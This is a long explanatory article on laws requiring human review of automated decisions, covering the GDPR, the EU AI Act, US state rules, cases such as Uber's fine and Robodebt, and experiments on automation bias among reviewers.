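# Human oversight mandates: rights to human review and human-in-the-loop requirements for AI

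## What the laws require of the human, and why

Human oversight mandates are legal rules that require a person to take part in, watch over or reconsider decisions that a machine makes or helps to make. They cover matters such as loans, jobs, welfare benefits and medical claims. France passed the earliest well-known one in 1978, the European Union followed in 1995, and several of the newest take effect in 2027. They differ a good deal in what they require the person to do and when.

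A German lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving an unfavourable credit score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and broadly outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

A lender can involve people in a refusal like this to different degrees. If a loan officer has to sign before the refusal takes effect, there is a human in the loop. If the software sends out refusals while an employee watches and can step in, the human is on the loop. If the score falls below a cut-off and the letter goes out with no meaningful human involvement, the refusal is a solely automated decision. A loan officer who signs a stack of refusals without opening a file is rubber-stamping (approving machine output without examining it), which is not meaningful involvement.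 Much of the law discussed below is meant to distinguish that officer from one who reads the file.

### What the human is for

Legislators seldom explain why they require a human. "Humans in the Loop" (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, criticizes this omission and lists nine roles a human might play.

The most obvious role for a human is corrective, as when a loan officer notices that an unpaid phone bill belongs to someone else with the same name as the applicant. A human can also provide resilience, by shutting the system down or taking over when it fails. The justificatory role is to give reasons for the decision, and the dignitary role is to spare the applicant from being treated as a data point. A human can provide accountability, as someone to blame or sue, and friction, by slowing the process down. A person may also be an interface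 who helps applicants deal with the system, a "warm body" whose job the rule preserves, or a stand-in whose presence shows that something was done about the problem.

A rule can serve one of these roles and fail another. A loan officer who listens patiently to OQ and then always confirms the score does something for OQ's dignity but corrects no errors. An auditor who quietly reverses one refusal in twenty corrects errors but gives OQ no hearing. Accountability can even harm the person in the loop, if the lender blames a loan officer who had neither the time nor the information to disagree. Whether a required human "works" therefore depends on which role the rule is meant to serve.

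### From the French data law to GDPR Article 22

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Public bodies and private firms could use a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Later laws mostly dropped this distinction between courts and other decision-makers. The 1978 law also let people learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

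Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people across the Union a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing of traits such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Explaining its thinking in 1992, the European Commission warned that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. But Article 15 applied only to solely automated decisions, so it did not cover the case that worried the Commission, in which a human makes the decision but defers to the machine.

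The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the design. Article 22 bans solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

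Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a lender puts a person between the credit score and the refusal, the article no longer applies, and the applicant loses its protections, including the right to human intervention. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that token involvement does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and an applicant has little way of finding out what the loan officer did.

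OQ's case gave the EU Court of Justice a chance to narrow the gap. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, since it only calculated a score and the lender refused the loan. The referring court in Wiesbaden pointed out that a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not have the information SCHUFA held.

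Under the ruling, a human signature at the lender no longer settles the matter. The test is now how heavily the signatory relied on the score. The Court did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly", and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised such scoring under one of the exceptions.

Scholars also disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it does, and Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that its binding articles require only general information about how a system works. The Court of Justice took a position much closer to Goodman and Flaxman's on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract. It held that people can demand an intelligible account of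 the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Its draft would rewrite the ban as a list of permitted cases and let a firm rely on contractual necessity even where a human could have made the decision. The Commission put this proposal in a data law bill, separate from its bill to amend the AI Act. The AI bill passed as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. None of the eleven changes that the reference site euaiact.com lists on its page *Digital Omnibus on AI* amends Article 22. The data bill was still before the Parliament and the Council in early 2026.

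### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, involving a human can take a decision outside the rule, whereas the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight for any high-risk AI system. A system is high-risk if it is used in an area that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or policing, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product. A system that scores people for credit is on the list whether or not a loan officer signs afterwards.

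Article 14 places the first obligation on the provider, the body that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseer to do:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for a human to decide on.
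- Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

These abilities belong to different jobs. A reviewer handling one applicant's case can reverse a refusal, while stopping the system is a job for someone who monitors thousands of refusals and notices a sudden rise in the rate. The Act requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to choose. The overseer has only to stay aware of automation bias, and nothing in the list requires anyone to show that overseers catch errors or ever override anything. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent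 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this in policing, migration and border control.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. The list does not include time, though "support" might be read to include it. The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now have to take measures to support AI literacy.

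Article 86 adds a right for people harmed by a decision that a deployer based on the output of a listed high-risk system. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right is not limited to decisions based solely on the system's output, so it still applies when a human signs off. However, the AI Act contains no general right to have a person reconsider the case.

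Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas of use and on 2 August 2027 for product safety. Regulation 2026/1744 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, on the ground that the technical standards and inspection bodies were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification.

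### Laws that define real review

If a law stops applying once a human signs off on a decision, it needs a test for whether that person actually reviewed the decision or just approved it. The United Kingdom, California and Colorado have each written such a test into their rules, with the UK's the least detailed and Colorado's the most.

British law requires the least of the human. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the old Article 22 and reversed its default. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions about people on most legal grounds, though strict rules remain for sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow a challenge. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the statute does not define. Organisations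 must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and the government can specify the phrase's meaning by regulation.

From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, weighs it alongside other relevant information, and is free to decide differently as a result. A business that does not meet all three requirements must offer people either a way to opt out of the technology or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including one for hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job, provided they work and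 do not discriminate unlawfully. A separate statute on firing and discipline, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a wider scope. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The duties apply when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool that only ranks candidates for a human can therefore qualify. People who suffer an adverse outcome may ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. They need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, its categories of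 input and the main factors behind it. They also must not "default to the system output", a requirement that covers the reviewer's behaviour, whereas most laws cover only qualifications.

There is a large qualification: the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. As of 3 December they were adopted but not yet final, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a commentary for recruiters that quotes the adopted text. The rules deal with the awkward problem of proof. Nobody outside the firm can see what went on in a hiring manager's head, so the rules presume that a score, rank or recommendation about a person mattered if the decision maker saw it before or during the decision. The firm can rebut the presumption with evidence of several kinds:

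- The decision maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority and the subject knowledge to carry out their own review.
- The firm reached a decision that went against the output.

For example, a manager might interview each candidate, read work samples and also look at an AI score. The presumption would apply, but the manager could probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hired the top name on the ranked list without looking at anything else would have no evidence to rebut it.

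In October, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier draft that presumed influence where a decision maker had reviewed the output and it agreed with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that the presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently, so the test "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a good reviewer and a good tool will agree most of the time, which makes agreement poor evidence of influence. The adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the decision maker saw the score, which covers at least as many cases. It seems defensible mainly because only the firm could have kept a record. It may also have the benefit of encouraging managers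 to make up their own minds before they look at the score.

If a firm rebuts the presumption, the applicant loses the right to request human review. In Colorado, as under the GDPR and in California, real human involvement in the initial decision takes it outside the law, including the right to a review afterward. Where the right still applies, the firm must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, which appears to rule out even a tool that would help the reviewer find mistakes in the first decision.

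Enforcement is weak for now. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 must first give the firm 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A court has also suspended enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law on free speech grounds, with the US Justice Department's support, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides and the state had requested. The order protects firms from investigation and penalties for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature has since replaced the law, but Staney describes the pause as still in effect in early December.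 Unless the court rules soon, the state will be unable to enforce firms' duties when they take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Other countries and treaties

Rules elsewhere use the same two triggers, either the absence of human involvement or the seriousness of the decision. The table covers Brazil's data protection law (LGPD), China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), Canada's directive for federal departments, two Council of Europe treaties, and the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 and governs federal agencies.

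| Rule | Trigger | What the human must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests, including credit profiles | Nothing specific: the person can request a review, but the law does not require a human to carry it out | In force since September 2020; a 2019 veto removed the human reviewer |
| China, PIPL Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | No set task: the person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means | In force since 1 November 2021 |
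| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions by federal departments, sorted into four impact levels | At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement; at levels III and IV a human makes the final decision | In effect since April 2019; revised since, most recently in 2025 |
| Council of Europe, Convention 108+, Article 9 | Solely automated decision that significantly affects a person | Take the person's views into consideration | Open for signature since October 2018; short of the 38 ratifications it needed at the end of 2025 |
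| Council of Europe, Framework Convention on AI | AI system that significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights | No set task: states must provide effective procedural safeguards and oversight suited to the risk | Open for signature since September 2024; takes effect after five ratifications, three of them by member states |
| United States, M-25-21 | "High-impact" federal AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Oversee and intervene as suits the use; give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Issued April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices |

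Canada's tiers are the clearest attempt to focus human attention on the decisions with the most at stake. Brazil dropped its requirement for human review. Its 2018 law promised review by a natural person, but a later decree removed those words, and when Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. The stated reasons were that human review would wreck the business models of many start-ups, interfere with the analysis of credit risk and reduce the supply of credit to consumers. If a program refuses a Brazilian a loan, the applicant can still demand a review, but the statute allows the lender to have another program conduct it.

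## What courts and inquiries found in real systems

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers from working. It was the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. Statutes describe what a reviewer should do, and cases like this one give some evidence of whether people were involved in a system's decisions and what they actually did.

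### No human at all

The Uber case began when 171 drivers in France complained to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took their complaints to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems deactivated accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, and persistently low customer ratings could lead to a permanent one. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", which brought the blocks under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch authority also said that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, and that Uber has since stopped both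 violations.

Uber disputes part of this, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. The authority found that a computer sometimes permanently closed accounts over low ratings, but Uber said it had never automated such a decision. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes temporary suspensions, and the authority based the fine on turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, put the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 revenue, below the legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026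 there was no final ruling.

An earlier case suggests that adding people to the process would not necessarily have helped Uber. Four drivers sued after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software flagged suspicious behaviour using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision under a protocol that required them to look at other facts as well. A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but only because the drivers had not contested it (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

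On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side, so it treated those three decisions as solely automated. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

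The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków team looked at anything, not that the team never did. Colorado's new rules also put the burden of proof on the company.

In a linked judgment the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give its drivers information they had requested, including the fraud probability score Ola had given them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. The finding of symbolic review concerned only Uber. Both companies had pleaded trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did against OQ. The court thought this plea disproportionate to the harm of unexplained dismissals, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where a barrister had advised the drivers' lawyer. In Italy, the data protection authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection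 supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021). Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, partly because couriers still had no way to reach a human.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with a much simpler machine. It used arithmetic, not AI. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Department of Human Services searched tax records for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the department was working from a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) lays out the process:

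1. Spread the year's employment income evenly across its fortnights.
2. Compare that average with the income the person had reported for a given fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, invite the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If they failed to prove it, demand the money back.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. Averaging therefore shows A$500 of undeclared income in each fortnight she was on the benefit, although she correctly reported earning nothing. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, pointed out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

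Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches in the records and could ask employers for payroll records to find out what a person had earned and when. Robodebt shifted most of that work to recipients, who might have to find payslips several years old. Officers had been able to investigate only about 20,000 cases a year. Without that limit, the department was sending out about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

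The facts of Robodebt are well established. A royal commission reported in 2023, and the Commonwealth has conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, and later undertook to repay it. A first settlement added about A$112 million, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

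The royal commission wrote that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That is true, but keeping an officer involved would have helped only if the officer had permission to check the debts. An officer ordered to average incomes would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly.

Many people at higher levels did review the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, which presumably helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in a 2017 investigation that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that two senior officials engaged in corrupt conduct,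 Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and Mark Withnell by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It cleared four other people and referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

So individual review worked at least some of the time, but oversight of the system as a whole failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) seems to have drawn a similar lesson. On automation, it recommended a clear route to review, published business rules that outside experts can examine, and a body with power to audit automated systems, but it did not call for a person in every decision. It separately recommended that senior officials be told of tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues.

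### A reviewer without information or time

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a model from 2013 to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. These officials had the file and knew that something was supposedly wrong with it, but Amnesty International's 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that they received no information about why the model had scored a family as high risk.

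Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. An official who had seen the reason for the score might have objected to it. Without the reason, the official could do little except search the file for a fault, and such a search often finds one, such as a missing signature or a parental contribution that was slightly too low.

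Under the tax administration's reading of the law, a small fault could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. (Earlier that year a court in The Hague had struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a separate system for predicting welfare fraud, for violating the right to private life.)

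How much of the harm the model caused is still debatable. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until 2019, and investigators pursued some groups of parents after suspicions arose about their childcare agencies, without using a risk score. Better-informed reviewers would have spared some families an investigation, but they could not have changed the rule that left families with ruinous debts over a missing receipt.

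The best-known figure on reviewers' time comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PXDX, a Cigna system that compares the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

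Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX is simple sorting technology without AI, and that the review never denies anyone care because it takes place after treatment. The patient may still get the bill, however. The company has a point that a doctor adds little to a comparison of two codes, but that means the doctor's signature adds little too. The patients who sued argued that they had been promised a doctor's judgment. A federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead in 2025.

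The dispute over nH Predict is more about whether staff had the authority to depart from the tool's predictions than whether they had time to review them. The tool, from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, employees could in theory depart from the prediction but risked their jobs by doing so. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

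Families of patients filed a class action in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the tool has an error rate of 90%. This widely quoted figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

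Legislators have responded by specifying who must approve denials of care. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. Colorado's governor approved a similar law, HB 26-1139, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, on 2 June 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, barring a referendum petition. Under the Colorado law, an insurer may not issue a denial based solely on an AI system's output. A clinician or other regulated professional who is competent in the clinical issues must review and approve the denial, and someone must check the terms of the plan. Insurers must also tell regulators what qualifications their reviewers have and keep audit logs. Approvals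 can be automatic, so human review delays only decisions that go against the patient.

Neither law sets a minimum time for a review. Qualified physicians at Cigna did approve each denial. A regulator or court would have to decide whether 1.2 seconds counts as "review", and the audit logs may be more useful for that than the signature. Colorado's law covers only AI systems, while California's also covers algorithms and other software tools. That difference could matter for a tool like PXDX, if Cigna's description of it is accurate.

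### An operator who could not react in time

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, which makes her a human on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

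| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It reclassified her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised a dangerous situation and began a one-second delay, which Uber had built in to prevent braking for false alarms |
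| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the wheel |

The board found that Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and most of the final six seconds. The warning came a fifth of a second before the crash, too late for anyone to respond usefully, but the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to stop or swerve. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

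The board also criticised Uber for reducing the crew from two people to one, switching off the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and doing little to check whether operators were paying attention. Watching a machine that nearly always drives correctly is dull, and people get worse at it the longer nothing happens.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts.

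The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident, with limited control over what the system did. Elish's 2019 paper draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on confusing instruments and automation.

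Elish's idea concerns how responsibility is divided, so it can apply even when the operator is at fault. Vasquez could have looked up, but she was the only person convicted over the Tempe crash and had the least say over how the car worked. This is a real drawback of oversight mandates, because a law that requires a named human to oversee every system also supplies someone to blame. Robodebt had no such person, and the inquiries there focused on senior officials and ministers.

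### Military decisions

Military rules on human control are looser than most civilian ones. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

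No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed one since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a text.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

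Human involvement can be minimal. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. No court or public inquiry has tested either account.

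### What the cases leave out

Court cases and inquiries show how human review can fail. An official may not know what to look for, a doctor may have only a second for the review, an employee may fear for her job, or an alarm may sound too late. Court files and inquiry reports contain details that companies are unlikely to volunteer, such as internal protocols and logs of timestamps.

These cases are poor evidence of how often human review works or fails. People sue over decisions that went wrong, and journalists write about the worst of them. If the team in Kraków looked at a fraud alert and let a driver keep working, that driver had no reason to go to court and may never have known about the alert. The Amsterdam judges noted that they had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. There may have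 been hundreds of such cases or none. Failures are hidden too, because most patients who never appealed a denial will not appear in any file, even if the denial was wrong.

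## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting some and counting how many the reviewers miss. That rate cannot be worked out from court files. By 2022, researchers had published enough of these experiments for Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, to argue that lawmakers were relying on an ability to catch mistakes that people mostly lack.

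### Green's critique and his remedy

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and most of those concern risk scores in American criminal courts and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

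Green thinks all three approaches to human oversight fail. A ban on solely automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add someone who only signs off on them. Discretion helps only if people override the system in the right cases, and he cites evidence that they often override it in the wrong ones. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Policies that require "meaningful" input call for people who can override the system, understand it and weigh other information. But most officials in high-stakes settings already have the power to override, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions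 to verify.

Reviewers have trouble catching an algorithm's errors partly because of the task they are given. Agencies buy algorithms that predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to identify the wrong predictions.

Green also argues that oversight policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, in which case it needs to be good enough for that purpose. He also shares Elish's worry about who gets blamed. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had himself put the system's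 error rate at 96%.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as a remedy. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, addressing how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the plan relies on a human overseer, the agency would need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would publish its justification and any experimental results, and the public or an accountable body would have to approve the system before it went live. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement that the city council approve surveillance technology.

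The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires no such evidence. The drawback is delay, during which officials keep deciding by themselves, with whatever errors and prejudices they already have. Green concedes that better-designed oversight might work to some extent, and calls this an open empirical question.

### When the machine is wrong

Some of the worst results come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but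 very experienced readers still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

Language models can mislead doctors too. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians who got unaltered advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the errors from lowering physicians' scores.

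HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and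 warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the discriminatory generic AI about as much as the fair one. Those deciding alone had slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. But participants often ignored the advice of both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

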